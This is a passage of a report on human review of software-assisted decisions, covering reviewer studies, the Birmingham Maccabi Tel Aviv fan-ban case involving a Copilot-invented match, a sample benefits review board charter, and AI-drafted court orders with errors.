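| Weak reason | Usable reason |
|---|---|
| Reviewed; agree with system | Refuse. By phone, the claimant reported needing help about one day a week, and the rule requires most days. The software's reason, no medical evidence, was wrong and does not appear in the letter. |

A tired reviewer has a reason to agree with the software if agreeing takes one click and overruling it takes a written paragraph. Asking for reasons in both cases removes that difference. It also gives the claimant something to challenge, perhaps by saying that their bad days have become more frequent.

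A reviewer who overrules the software should also give a reason that somebody else can check, such as "The hospital letter was missing from the software's file." *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, points out that a judge may know relevant things that the software's data lack, but may also react to a defendant's demeanour or simply be tired. A reason like "The claimant sounded genuine" could come from either relevant knowledge or one of these other influences.

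Hopkins warns that organisations tend to leave out the time these checks take when they count what AI saves. If a tool saves ten minutes of drafting and an experienced colleague spends fifteen checking the result, the work has moved to the colleague. The invented agency's ten reviewers could examine 600 files a week at 30 minutes each. If one file in five needs a phone call and an archive search that together add 40 minutes, the average rises to 38 minutes and the reviewers get through about 470. The agency should plan for 470, because reviewers expected to finish 600 will stop making the calls.

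### Approving one version

By now there are three letters: the software's refusal, the caseworker's lightly edited copy and the reviewer's new decision. The payment system still holds a code for "refused". An approval that says only "claim reviewed" could be attached to any of these.

The reviewer should approve a numbered version of the letter together with the matching payment instruction. The case system can store a fingerprint of each, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters a single character. The system should send only the versions whose fingerprints match the approved ones, and any later edit should cancel the approval. The next day, someone should compare what the system sent with what the reviewer approved.

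In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), the lawyer mentioned earlier told Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal that he had corrected an AI-generated draft but picked up the uncorrected version while making final edits, and filed that one. He said he normally verified every citation in the software's draft and then revised it. The draft he filed cited a nonexistent case from the same court. The court dismissed the petition in June and in August referred him to the Florida Bar for possible discipline.

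Only the lawyer's word supports this account, and the judges referred to it throughout as his allegation. He promised to confirm in future that he was filing the correct draft, but he could forget to check. A system that blocks unapproved drafts from being sent would work even if he forgot.

Version control would not have saved the petition. The lawyer gave the court the corrected draft he had meant to file, and the judges found that it left out all the controlling law. Florida courts had held since at least 1979 that they had no jurisdiction over this kind of petition. He said he had checked every citation in the draft, but that covered only the cases already in it. He would have found the missing cases by first asking what the law required him to show and then looking for authority on each point, as the reviewer did with the benefit rules.

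### How reviewers respond to software

Much of the older evidence comes from American courts, where judges see scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Judges often override them, but there is little evidence on when overriding improves a decision.

Human review can make decisions worse. In Kentucky, a reform set a default bail recommendation based on risk scores. Judges overrode it to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, according to Lee, Alvero and colleagues' summary of earlier studies in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). In Virginia, judges followed the scores to some extent when sentencing, but they were lenient towards young defendants with high scores and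 used the scores less over time.

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment during the 2021–22 admissions round at a selective American university. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission about equally well. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside the file, taken from one of the two models chosen at random. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, so the researchers could test whether applicants did better when officers saw the higher score.

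Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, the university admitted about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower. The gap of 0.42 percentage points could easily be chance. The data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point, but a one-point effect remains possible and would matter to applicants, because it would raise a 4% chance of admission by a quarter.

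It also doesn't show that the officers were correcting the models. Lee and colleagues note that the officers may have given the score little weight, or may have relied on it while ignoring small differences. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, not as a recommendation, and the officers also had recommendation letters that the models had not used. Their position was very different from that of a caseworker who opens a claim and finds a refusal already drafted.

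A study from a European Commission research centre came closer to that position. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or decided how much borrowed money to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well. One group had no AI. Another received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the third from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on its model might lead them to discriminate.

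The professionals followed the two models at the same low rate. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more money by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

Yet the discriminatory advice changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. So people who frequently disagree with software can still pass on its bias, and an agency can't treat a high override rate as proof that its reviewers are doing their job.

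The professionals' own preferences, which the researchers had recorded beforehand by asking which kinds of applicant they favoured, also influenced their choices, about equally with either model or none. The oversight article of the EU AI Act names only automation bias among psychological biases, so training based on it alone would not have prepared these people for their own biases. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for guidance on when to override and feedback on how their decisions had turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases.

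A third experiment tested whether people check work differently depending on who they think produced it. Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) gave human resources and finance managers 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. Each manager read that the documents came from either an AI tool, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex.

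The finding that managers caught 18% fewer errors when the AI was an "employee" did not apply to the whole group studied. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) and Rogelberg's *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026) both describe it as if it did, and BCG's article attributes it to a study of more than 1,200 managers. According to Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, 1,261 managers took part in a survey, 813 gave usable responses in the experiment, and the overall differences between the three groups were not statistically significant.

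The drop appeared among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* puts it at about 16% compared with the AI tool group. These managers were also more likely to ask someone else to recheck the work. They made up 23% of those surveyed. If the share was similar in the experiment, that is about 190 people divided among three groups, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on the exact figure. It is still a good reason to call software "software" on the review screen, since the change is easy to make.

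Overall, managers who thought a person had written the documents did not differ detectably from those who thought a tool had. If that holds elsewhere, telling reviewers that a machine wrote something won't by itself make them find more errors. A declaration of AI use helps when it triggers a different check, such as looking up every source.

The evidence closest to benefits work comes from Los Angeles. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with nonprofit caseworkers who help people claim benefits. Caseworkers without help answered 49% of questions correctly. Others saw suggestions from a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers varied from 53% to 100%. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that accuracy improved by 40% on average, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. Nava, the company that built the chatbot,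 also helped to evaluate it, as shown by the author list of *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues).

A higher average accuracy is good for claimants, but it is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch the software's errors. Suppose a caseworker gets 49% of cases right alone, then starts copying every answer from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. The caseworker's accuracy rises by 31 points without their catching a single wrong suggestion. To judge reviewers, an agency needs their results on the cases where the software was wrong.

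An evaluation of human review also needs results from people who have used the software for months. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, looked at 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes as people keep using a tool. Reviewers may grow more trusting, start to ignore alerts, or learn when the tool tends to fail. In the Los Angeles project, a 14-week pilot followed the experiment, and caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time.

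### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks governments ask far too much of reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and similar texts on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. The seven steps above are meant to organise that judgement.

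He argues that the policies assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but most of the research suggests that they can't do so reliably. The requirement therefore gives little protection. He also argues that it makes a faulty or controversial system look safe enough to adopt, and lets agencies and suppliers shift the blame for its errors onto front-line staff. On this view, a weak review can be worse than none, because without it the agency would have had to defend the system itself.

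The European experiment supports the first part, and so does one by Sele and Chugunova. As Lee and colleagues summarise it, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

The best-known case of people resisting a machine's errors comes from child-welfare screening. Hotline workers used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, the system miscalculated some of the inputs about families' earlier contact with child-welfare services, so some scores were wrong. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, reports that De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found the workers' choices matched the correct scores, which the workers had not seen, better than the wrong ones on their screens. According to Lee and colleagues, workers followed a score less often when it was wrong, even though overriding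 it required a supervisor's approval.

Other studies that Lee and colleagues cite support the same conclusion. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward was 20% under the screening algorithm alone, but 9% when call screeners used their own judgement alongside it. At Georgia State University, about two thirds of student advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context that the algorithm lacked.

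Different conditions explain much of the disagreement. The hotline workers could look up the correct family history in the agency's data systems. They had long experience of screening calls without a score, and they had real freedom to depart from the score. The European professionals saw only the characteristics that the generic model used, and they never learned how their choices turned out. Because they had no records to check facts against, their experiment could test whether people resist a bias they have been told about, but not whether they would notice a wrong fact.

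The main argument for reading the original evidence and verifying decisive facts outside the file is that a reviewer who has only the software's inputs and its answer can do little except trust or distrust that answer. But better information and freedom to override the software are not enough. Kentucky's judges had that freedom, and many used it to treat Black defendants more harshly.

None of this answers the second part of Green's argument. The hotline's real problem was a faulty calculation, which somebody needed to fix. If experienced staff quietly make up for bad scores, managers may take the good results as proof that the software works and replace those staff with people who have never done the job without it.

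Green would let governments use algorithms with human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then have to review and approve that justification. If the evidence is insufficient, the agency should not use the algorithm.

That standard is demanding, and caseworkers who get only 49% of hard questions right without help may leave many people worse off while an agency waits for proof. Still, the agency should bear the burden of proof. If it names human review as its safeguard, it should be able to show that its reviewers find errors, for example by placing known errors in the queue, and should not rely on a law's assumption that they will.

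A reviewer also needs a way to report a fault in the system itself. Following the seven steps got one claimant a payment, but until someone changes how the software searches the archive, it will keep missing the letters of everyone else who has changed their name.

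## Setting up a review board

A reviewer can take a fault like the missing hospital letters to a review board, which can question the people who run the system and press them to change it. But the board's members get most of their information from other people, often the ones whose work they are examining. In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham, England, advised barring an Israeli football club's supporters from a match, relying largely on what the police had told it. Eight days later the police gave the group a report citing an earlier match that never took place.

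### The Birmingham case

Safety advisory groups bring councils, emergency services and event organisers together to advise on safety at public events. Birmingham City Council's group had to consider a match on 6 November 2025 between Aston Villa, a local club, and Maccabi Tel Aviv. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, police had high-confidence intelligence of tension in the city, including a call for local people to "arm themselves".

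West Midlands Police first planned to accommodate the visiting supporters. The force changed its position after reading official Dutch reports and holding a video call with Dutch police, who had dealt with disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, later examined the force's evidence at the Home Secretary's request. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) found that nobody had recorded the call and that the officer who took part had disposed of his handwritten note after turning it into an email.

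The order of events matters, because press accounts sometimes ran them together:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 October | Police hold the video call with their Dutch counterparts |
| 7 October | A police commander briefs the safety group orally, without material inaccuracy |
| 9 October | The group's chair asks the police for a clearer rationale for excluding away fans |
| 10 October | A more senior commander replies in a letter that contains false statements about Amsterdam |
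| 16 October | After a second oral briefing, which repeats none of those statements, the group advises giving Maccabi supporters no tickets |
| 20 October | Maccabi announces that it will decline any tickets |
| 24 October | The group meets to consider the question afresh, using a written police report that cites the invented match |

The group had therefore already given its first advice when it received the claim about the invented match, supposedly against West Ham in November 2023. (The source for Maccabi's announcement is Parallel Parliament's *West Midlands Police*, a record of a parliamentary debate.) The meeting of 24 October was still more than a formality. Birmingham City Council's *Safety Advisory Group meetings regarding Aston Villa v Maccabi Tel Aviv* (2025) reports that the chair had described it as a new assessment "starting afresh" and had asked for evidence robust enough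 to rely on.

One police interviewee told Cooke that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI tool. On 1 December the chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told MPs that the force had not used AI and blamed "social media scraping". On 6 January he told them that a Google search was to blame, which he corrected in a letter six days later. The MPs accepted that he had not known, but noted that staff had disclosed the AI use internally by the time of his second answer. He has since retired, and the police watchdog, the IOPC, is investigating the conduct of Guildford and four others.

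Cooke attributes only the invented match to Copilot. The MPs, who saw confidential evidence, conclude that an AI search also supplied some of the questionable information in the letter of 10 October. If they are right, AI output reached the group's chair before the first decision, even though the invented match did not. Either way, the group received undeclared machine work presented as police intelligence, which is an attribution error.

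Many of the other false statements would have misled the group just as badly if a person had made them up:

| Police report of 24 October | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter went into a canal, apparently thrown by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
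| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions a single assault on one driver |
| Several officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

None of this proves the ban was wrong. The group also had to consider protests, and a well-informed group might have given the same advice. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played a part in the police recommendation. He blamed confirmation bias, meaning that officers favoured evidence for a conclusion they had already reached.

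### Why the group accepted the police account

Cooke criticised how the police dealt with the group as well as what they told it. The force sent unusually many people to the meetings, and they were unusually senior. The College of Policing's *Events* guidance asks for senior police representation under a chair from the local authority, so seniority alone did not breach good practice. But the police also wrote the evidence, recommended the decision and made up much of the meeting. Cooke concluded that they had argued so forcefully that members had little or no option but to accept their argument.

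Some material in the report of 24 October had also bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing it. The group had no way of knowing this. Its members could reasonably have assumed that a police intelligence report had gone through the police intelligence unit.

The police consulted the local Jewish community only after recommending the ban. Before that, they had spoken to the Community Security Trust, a Jewish security charity, whose representative warned that he did not speak for local people. The charity's regional representative had also told them that a ban would feel like an attack on the Jewish community. Yet on 7 October the police told the group that "Jewish community groups" were among those with concerns about the match. Moving the decisive meeting forward to 16 October, at Aston Villa's request, made this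 worse.

The police were similarly selective abroad. The Home Secretary told MPs that they spoke to Dutch police but not to police in Greece, Ukraine or Denmark, where Maccabi had played more recently and more peacefully (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The group saw the result and could not tell what the police had left out.

The MPs were harder on the group itself. They thought it should have challenged the police, because events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. They also said it had accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards, which gave the police a chance to "harden" their case. That criticism is fair, although the chair did ask for a better rationale on 9 October. The answer came from the people who had made the recommendation, and nobody checked it.

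The inspectorate published its full report in September 2026, under a new chief inspector. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports findings that safety groups vary widely, that some councils have none, and that training does not prepare police commanders to work with them. New guidance, due by the end of 2026, should tell members to declare AI use and to have a person verify anything AI-generated. Verification is the more useful of the two, because the evidence the MPs saw suggests that the Copilot search was unauthorised and that senior officers did not at first know about it, so a declaration form might well not have mentioned it.

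### Members, and who picks the cases

A board for benefit decisions needs someone who knows the rules, someone who can read medical evidence and someone who understands how the software gets its data. It also needs people who have claimed benefits, because they are the most likely to ask what happens to a letter sent under a former name. On a board this varied, however, each specialist may defer to the others. For example, a lawyer who sees a doctor nod at a medical summary will probably not ask to read the letters behind it. Seven members is a sensible size because it covers the main kinds of knowledge and still lets everyone speak.

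Members with a stake in the outcome are a harder problem. The Birmingham group included councillors who had campaigned against the match. One had appeared in a video promoting a petition to cancel it and did not declare this at the first meeting, although she later withdrew. Another declared his interest but still passed on his community's view that the match should not go ahead. The Home Affairs Committee could not determine whether politics had decided the matter, but it recommended keeping elected politicians off such groups.

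A benefits board should follow that advice, but it should not extend it to everyone with a point of view. People who have been wrongly refused benefits have opinions about refusals, and those opinions are part of the reason for inviting them. Members should leave the room if they have campaigned on, worked on or could gain from the particular case or system in front of the board, because declaring an interest does not remove it.

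The unit that made the decisions and the company that supplied the software should have no vote. But without their help, outsiders may not know that the archive stores former surnames in a separate field, and may spend an afternoon on a question that a technician could answer in a minute. The agency and the supplier should each send one person to answer questions, and both should leave before the members discuss the case. The supplier's contract should require it to answer. Independence also depends on money and tenure. If the head of the benefits unit can decline to renew a member's appointment, that member has a reason to avoid criticizing the unit.

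The choice of cases can settle the result before the board meets. In Birmingham, the national regulator of sports grounds first suggested convening the group, the club and the police supported the idea, and the council's chair made the formal decision. That was a reasonable mixture. But on 8 October the police commander asked the group specifically to review the attendance of away supporters, although the police had other options, such as a "bubble" that keeps visiting fans apart from home fans and residents. A group that has to accept or reject one proposal will look less closely at the alternatives than one that chooses among several.

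Suppose the invented benefits agency's board meets for six hours every four weeks and spends half an hour on each item. It can deal with 12 items, while the agency's software refuses 40,000 claims in the same period. The board cannot act as a second set of reviewers, so most of its items should be groups of similar cases, such as forty people whose evidence the software missed.

If the agency chooses all 12 items, it can steer the board towards problems it has already solved. If the members choose them all, they may keep returning to whatever interests them. To avoid this, the board could take four items from reviewers who suspect a fault, four at random from cases reviewers judged sound, two from organisations that help claimants, and two from the chair. The agency could ask for extra items but not remove any.

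### Evidence and dissent

Members should see the original documents, not only a summary. Suppose five members each read the full file separately, and each has a 30% chance of noticing that a hospital letter is missing. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If all five read the same summary, and it gives no hint of the missing letter, the chance is close to zero, and adding ten more members would not help.

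The figure of 83% holds only if members read the files and their mistakes are unrelated, which is optimistic for people with similar training. The seven members are unlikely to read 300 pages each, so the secretary should attach the original document to each decisive claim and leave the rest of the file open for anyone who wants it.

Privacy is a stronger objection. The police report of 24 October contained sensitive intelligence that the force should have redacted, and somebody leaked the report to the media. Medical files deserve at least as much care. Members can read them on a secure system that records who opened what. An independent secretary, not the unit under examination, should first remove details irrelevant to the question, and members should be able to ask what was removed.

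For each decisive fact, the unit presenting the case should state where it came from, who checked it and whether software supplied it. The unit should also list the people it did not consult and the evidence against its case. In Birmingham, this would have helped more than general scepticism, because a board member could have asked which fixture list contained the West Ham match, or why the police had not called Athens.

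Many organisations appoint one person to argue against each proposal. This gives members permission to object, which helps a lot when they face several senior officers. But colleagues may discount objections that they know the person had to make, and may leave all the arguing to that person. Rotating the job reduces both problems a little.

In the Birmingham exchange of 9 and 10 October, the chair questioned the recommendation and received a letter that was firmer and less accurate than the briefing it supported. A challenging member who can only question the unit that produced the evidence may therefore make that evidence worse. The member also needs a few hours of a researcher's time and the right to contact outside sources directly. With these, the Birmingham chair could have asked the Dutch police, as The Sunday Times did a month later.

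**Quorum.** A quorum is the smallest number of members who can take a valid decision. The rule needs to specify which members must attend as well as how many, because otherwise five officials could decide everything without a claimant present. A board of seven could require five members, including the chair or deputy and at least one person with experience of claiming. One absence could then delay every decision, so each essential member needs a named deputy.

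Members should write down a provisional view before they meet, for the same reason that a reviewer should do so before opening the software's output. The minutes should then record the vote and the minority's reasons. Aiming for consensus, as some chairs prefer, hides useful information, although it can be kinder and makes the result look stronger. If two of seven members thought the medical evidence was inadequate, the agency ought to know before it refuses another thousand people on similar evidence.

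### Powers, deadlines and publication

An advisory board can be frank without taking over the job of officials who answer for the result. But its advice can in effect become the decision, while everyone involved denies responsibility for it. The Birmingham group formally only advised, and the council was responsible for the conditions of the ground's safety certificate. The police and crime commissioner, an elected official who oversees the force, told MPs that the decision was not the force's and that the group was accountable for it. The council's leader agreed with the MPs that the police had been the "key drivers" (Birmingham City Council's *Statement regarding Home Affairs Committee report* (2026)).

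Binding powers have drawbacks too. A board that meets once a month and can order a large agency to change its software may cause harm that its members never see. It may also lack the legal authority to award anyone a benefit. The board could reasonably make binding decisions on individual cases, but only in the claimant's favour, and non-binding recommendations about systems. The agency's chief executive would have to accept each recommendation or publish reasons for rejecting it within 14 days. If the agency rejected a recommendation to search archives under former surnames because it was too expensive, the public could then see the cost estimate.

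Some questions will be too large for any such board. The MPs found that the Birmingham group was not equipped to weigh community relations or national politics against safety, and they recommended considering a way to escalate such rare cases. In the Home Affairs Committee's *4th Special Report* (2026), the government committed to exploring stronger guidance. A benefits board will face a similar limit if it finds that the software applies a cruel rule correctly. It can refer the problem to the minister, but it should not quietly pretend that the rule is different.

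Agencies will resist the board's power to suspend a system more than any of its other powers, and their objection has some force. If the board stopped the invented agency's software from refusing anyone, 10,000 claims a week would go to ten reviewers who can together examine about 470. Thousands of eligible people would have to wait along with the ineligible ones, so a board that can only suspend the whole system will hardly ever do it.

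A narrower hold is more practical. Suppose 150 of each week's refusals go to people with a former name on record. If each file needs the full 70 minutes, including a phone call and an archive search, reviewing them would take 175 of the reviewers' 300 weekly hours. That is more than half their time, but it is possible, and the other 9,850 refusals could proceed without a hold. The hold would miss anyone whose former name the agency had never recorded.

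Holds need to be quick, so the chair and two other members should be able to impose one within two working days. It should lapse after 28 days unless the full board confirms it. Three people could misuse this power, but delaying some refusals by a few weeks does less harm than a mistaken refusal that may leave someone without a home.

Deadlines protect claimants from a board that keeps asking for more documents, but they can also push members into deciding before the evidence is ready. In Birmingham, the last stage before the decision took eight days, from the police commander's letter of 8 October to the meeting on 16 October, when the match was still three weeks away. The club needed time to plan and sell tickets, but if the group had been able to postpone by a few days when a required consultation was missing, it might have heard from local Jewish residents before deciding.

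The consequence of a missed deadline should depend on who would bear the loss. If the agency sends its papers late on a plan to stop someone's payments, the payments should continue until the board has met. With a new claim, there are no payments to continue and delay hurts the claimant, so the board should decide on the evidence it has or order a reviewer to gather what is missing by a fixed date.

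Publication lets outsiders catch mistakes that board members missed. Most of the errors came to light only after The Sunday Times obtained a police document, apparently the report of 24 October, and asked the Dutch police about its contents. To avoid depending on a leak, a board can publish its reasons, votes and sources after removing anything that identifies a claimant. The usual objection, that members will speak less freely, is a good argument against publishing a transcript but a weak one against publishing reasons.

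The board should also issue its own account of each decision. The Birmingham group advised against allowing away fans for several reasons, including protest and wider public safety. In interviews afterwards, police focused on the behaviour of Maccabi's supporters, and they drew some of their media messages from the flawed report. Cooke thought this was careless rather than deliberate, but the public still got a distorted account of the group's decision.

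### How other boards work

Independent medical review is the model that has handled the most cases. In New York, patients can take an insurer's refusal to an outside reviewer whose decision binds the insurer. The ACDIS figures given earlier imply roughly 7,000 cases a year and about 24,000 reversals in total. No committee could discuss that many cases, but the system can handle them because it sends each one to individual clinicians, who work to a deadline and don't need to agree on a policy.

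This kind of review is weak because it deals with refusals one at a time, and only if the patient persists. A reviewer who repeatedly reverses the same mistake has no power to stop the insurer from making it again. Medicare's private plans require less persistence because a refusal upheld on the first appeal goes to an independent reviewer automatically, but the patient still has to make that first appeal.

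Some hospitals have committees that examine algorithms before doctors use them. Duke Health in North Carolina set one up in 2021 and was overseeing about 50 algorithms by the following year. An algorithm may first run silently, processing current patients' data while staff work without seeing its output. The committee can then compare the algorithm's predictions with what happened and withhold approval if the predictions are poor. It keeps monitoring the algorithms it approves.

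A benefits agency could copy the silent trial quite cheaply by running new software alongside caseworkers for a month and having reviewers examine a sample of the claims the software would have refused. This would catch some faults before they hurt anyone. But a committee that concentrates on whole systems may never meet the person whose letter is missing, and good average results can hide a hundred such people. The committee also depends on somebody telling it that a tool exists.

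West Midlands Police, the force that used Copilot, already had an ethics committee for data projects. The force and the local police and crime commissioner set it up in 2019 with outside members, who advise on proposed tools and publish their advice. In 2020 the committee unanimously rejected a system for predicting serious violence, after the system's developers found a coding error that had made it look far more accurate than it was. So an advisory committee can refuse to support a project, and publishing its refusal gives it some weight.

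Nobody could have expected that committee to prevent the Birmingham errors, because unauthorised Copilot searches are not submitted for ethical approval. Such advisory groups also vary in how they work. The police inspectorate's *An inspection into activism and impartiality in policing* (2024) found that forces had no up-to-date guidance for their external advisory groups.

| Model | What it examines | Power | What it tends to miss |
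|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham safety group | One event, over four meetings | Advice that proved decisive | Faults in evidence from a powerful member |
| New York medical review | About 7,000 refusals a year | Binding on the insurer | People who never appeal, and repeated faults |
| Hospital algorithm committee | Whole systems, before and during use | Can withhold approval | Individual patients, and tools nobody registers |
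| Police data ethics committee | Proposed projects | Published advice | Everyday use of general AI tools |

The medical reviewers and the hospital committee make up for each other's main weakness, so a benefits agency should borrow from both when it sets up a review board. The board needs the power to correct a person's case and to pause the system that got it wrong. Publishing the board's advice costs little and makes the advice awkward for the agency to ignore.

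### A sample charter

This charter is for the report's fictional benefits agency, whose ten reviewers continue to examine individual files. The agency would have to adapt the charter to the law that governs its decisions.

> **Charter of the Benefits Decision Review Board**
>
> 1. **Purpose.** The board examines adverse decisions that software helped to make, and the faults behind them. Claimants keep every right of appeal.
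>
> 2. **Members.** The board has seven voting members: an independent chair, a benefits lawyer, a doctor, a data specialist, an experienced caseworker from another agency and two people who have claimed benefits. They serve one term of four years. The agency may remove a member only for misconduct or prolonged absence.
>
> 3. **Interests.** Elected politicians and employees of the agency or its suppliers may not be members. A member who has worked on, campaigned on or could gain from a matter leaves the room while the board considers it.
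>
> 4. **Cases.** The board meets every four weeks and takes 12 items: four from reviewers, four chosen at random from cases that reviewers passed, two from claimants' organisations and two from the chair. The agency may add items but not remove them.
>
> 5. **Evidence.** Five working days before a meeting, members receive the original documents behind each decisive fact, with its source, the name of whoever checked it and any software used. The agency also lists contrary evidence, rejected options and anyone affected whom it has not consulted.
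>
> 6. **Challenge.** One member, in rotation, tests the agency's case and may contact outside sources. The agency and the supplier may each send one person to answer questions. Both leave before the discussion.
>
> 7. **Voting.** A quorum is five members, including the chair or deputy and one member who has claimed benefits. Members write down a provisional view before the meeting. A majority decides, and the minutes give the minority's reasons.
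>
> 8. **Individual cases.** The board may change a decision in the claimant's favour but may not make a claimant worse off. The agency carries out the change within five working days.
>
> 9. **Systems.** The board may recommend changes to software, rules or staffing. The chief executive accepts each recommendation or publishes reasons for rejecting it within 14 days. The board may refer a question of law or policy to the minister.
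>
> 10. **Holds.** The chair and two members may stop a defined group of automated refusals within two working days. The hold ends after 28 days unless the full board renews it. Reviewers decide the affected claims in the meantime.
>
> 11. **Late papers.** If the agency misses a deadline, it may not stop or reduce a payment until the board has considered the case. For a new claim, the board decides on the evidence it has or sets a date for a reviewer to obtain more.
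>
> 12. **Publication.** Within ten working days of each meeting, the board publishes its decisions, reasons, votes and sources, without details that could identify a claimant. The agency may correct factual errors before publication but not change the board's conclusions.

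## Deciding who answers for an error

A reviewer can correct one claimant's decision, and a review board can press for changes to the software, but the organisation must still decide who answers for the mistake. Usually several people contributed to it. In the hypothetical disability claim, a caseworker and a team leader both approved the software's reasons, a manager had accepted software with a faulty archive search, and nobody had the job of looking for other claimants with the same problem. If the agency considers responsibility only after the error comes to light, everyone involved will have a reason to blame somebody else.

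### Four responsibilities

Doing the work, checking it, providing the system and its resources, and putting things right are separate jobs, and the agency should put a name or a role beside each one before it starts using the software:

| Responsibility | Who holds it | What that person answers for | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | The caseworker who signs | An honest declaration of what software wrote and what the caseworker checked | Approved tools and a usable form |
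| Checking it | The reviewer | Reading the evidence and reaching their own decision | About 38 minutes a file, access to the archive and power to overturn |
| The system and its resources | The director of operations | Software settings, staffing and the supplier's contract | A budget and power to stop automated refusals |
| Putting things right | The head of corrections | Telling people, paying them and looking for others affected | Authority to pay before anyone has settled who was at fault |

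The second column should name someone a claimant can phone, not a group such as "the project team". The job of putting errors right is easy to forget because it involves no work on launch day. It should not go to the director of operations, who would have to admit a possible mistake of their own whenever a claimant was owed money.

The agency can easily test these arrangements by giving all four people an imaginary error, such as the missing letter, and asking what each would do on the first morning. If the reviewer expects the director to search for other claimants, and the director expects the head of corrections to do it, the agency has found a gap in responsibility before anyone is harmed.

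Each person should then accept the job in writing, or refuse it in writing and say what is missing. If a more senior manager goes ahead without it, that manager answers for the consequences.

### When a signature proves little

A signature shows who accepted responsibility for a decision, but not whether that person could have changed it. If managers give ten reviewers 10,000 files a week, leaving 1.8 minutes for each, a signature proves only that somebody opened the file. A reviewer with plenty of time but no access to the archive still can't find the hospital letter. One who finds it but needs a manager's permission to award the benefit may eventually stop asking.

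With each signature, the case system should store how much time the reviewer had, which documents they opened and whether they could have changed the result alone. A reviewer who had 38 minutes and never opened the medical evidence answers for the poor check, but if a manager allowed only 1.8 minutes, the manager answers for it. These logs are crude, since a file left open unread can look the same as one reviewed carefully, but they make it harder for a manager to treat every signature as proof of a proper check.

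In 2025, orders went out in the names of two American federal judges before the usual review. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi paused a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, lawyers for the state complained that the order named parties who were not in the case, referred to four people who appeared nowhere in it, and misquoted the law. A law clerk had drafted the order with the AI tool Perplexity.

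Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had issued an opinion in a securities case three weeks earlier. Defence lawyers told Neals that it contained errors, including invented quotations and misstated outcomes of earlier cases, according to Grassley (2025), the senator who chairs the committee. Bloomberg Law reported that an intern had used ChatGPT for the legal research. Both judges withdrew their orders.

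Wingate (2025) attributed the errors to "a lapse in human oversight" and said staff had posted an early draft instead of the final one. A second law clerk must now review every draft independently before it reaches him, and staff attach a printed copy of every case the draft cites. According to FedScoop, Neals put an existing verbal ban on AI into writing for all clerks and interns. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* records that he also adopted several levels of review.

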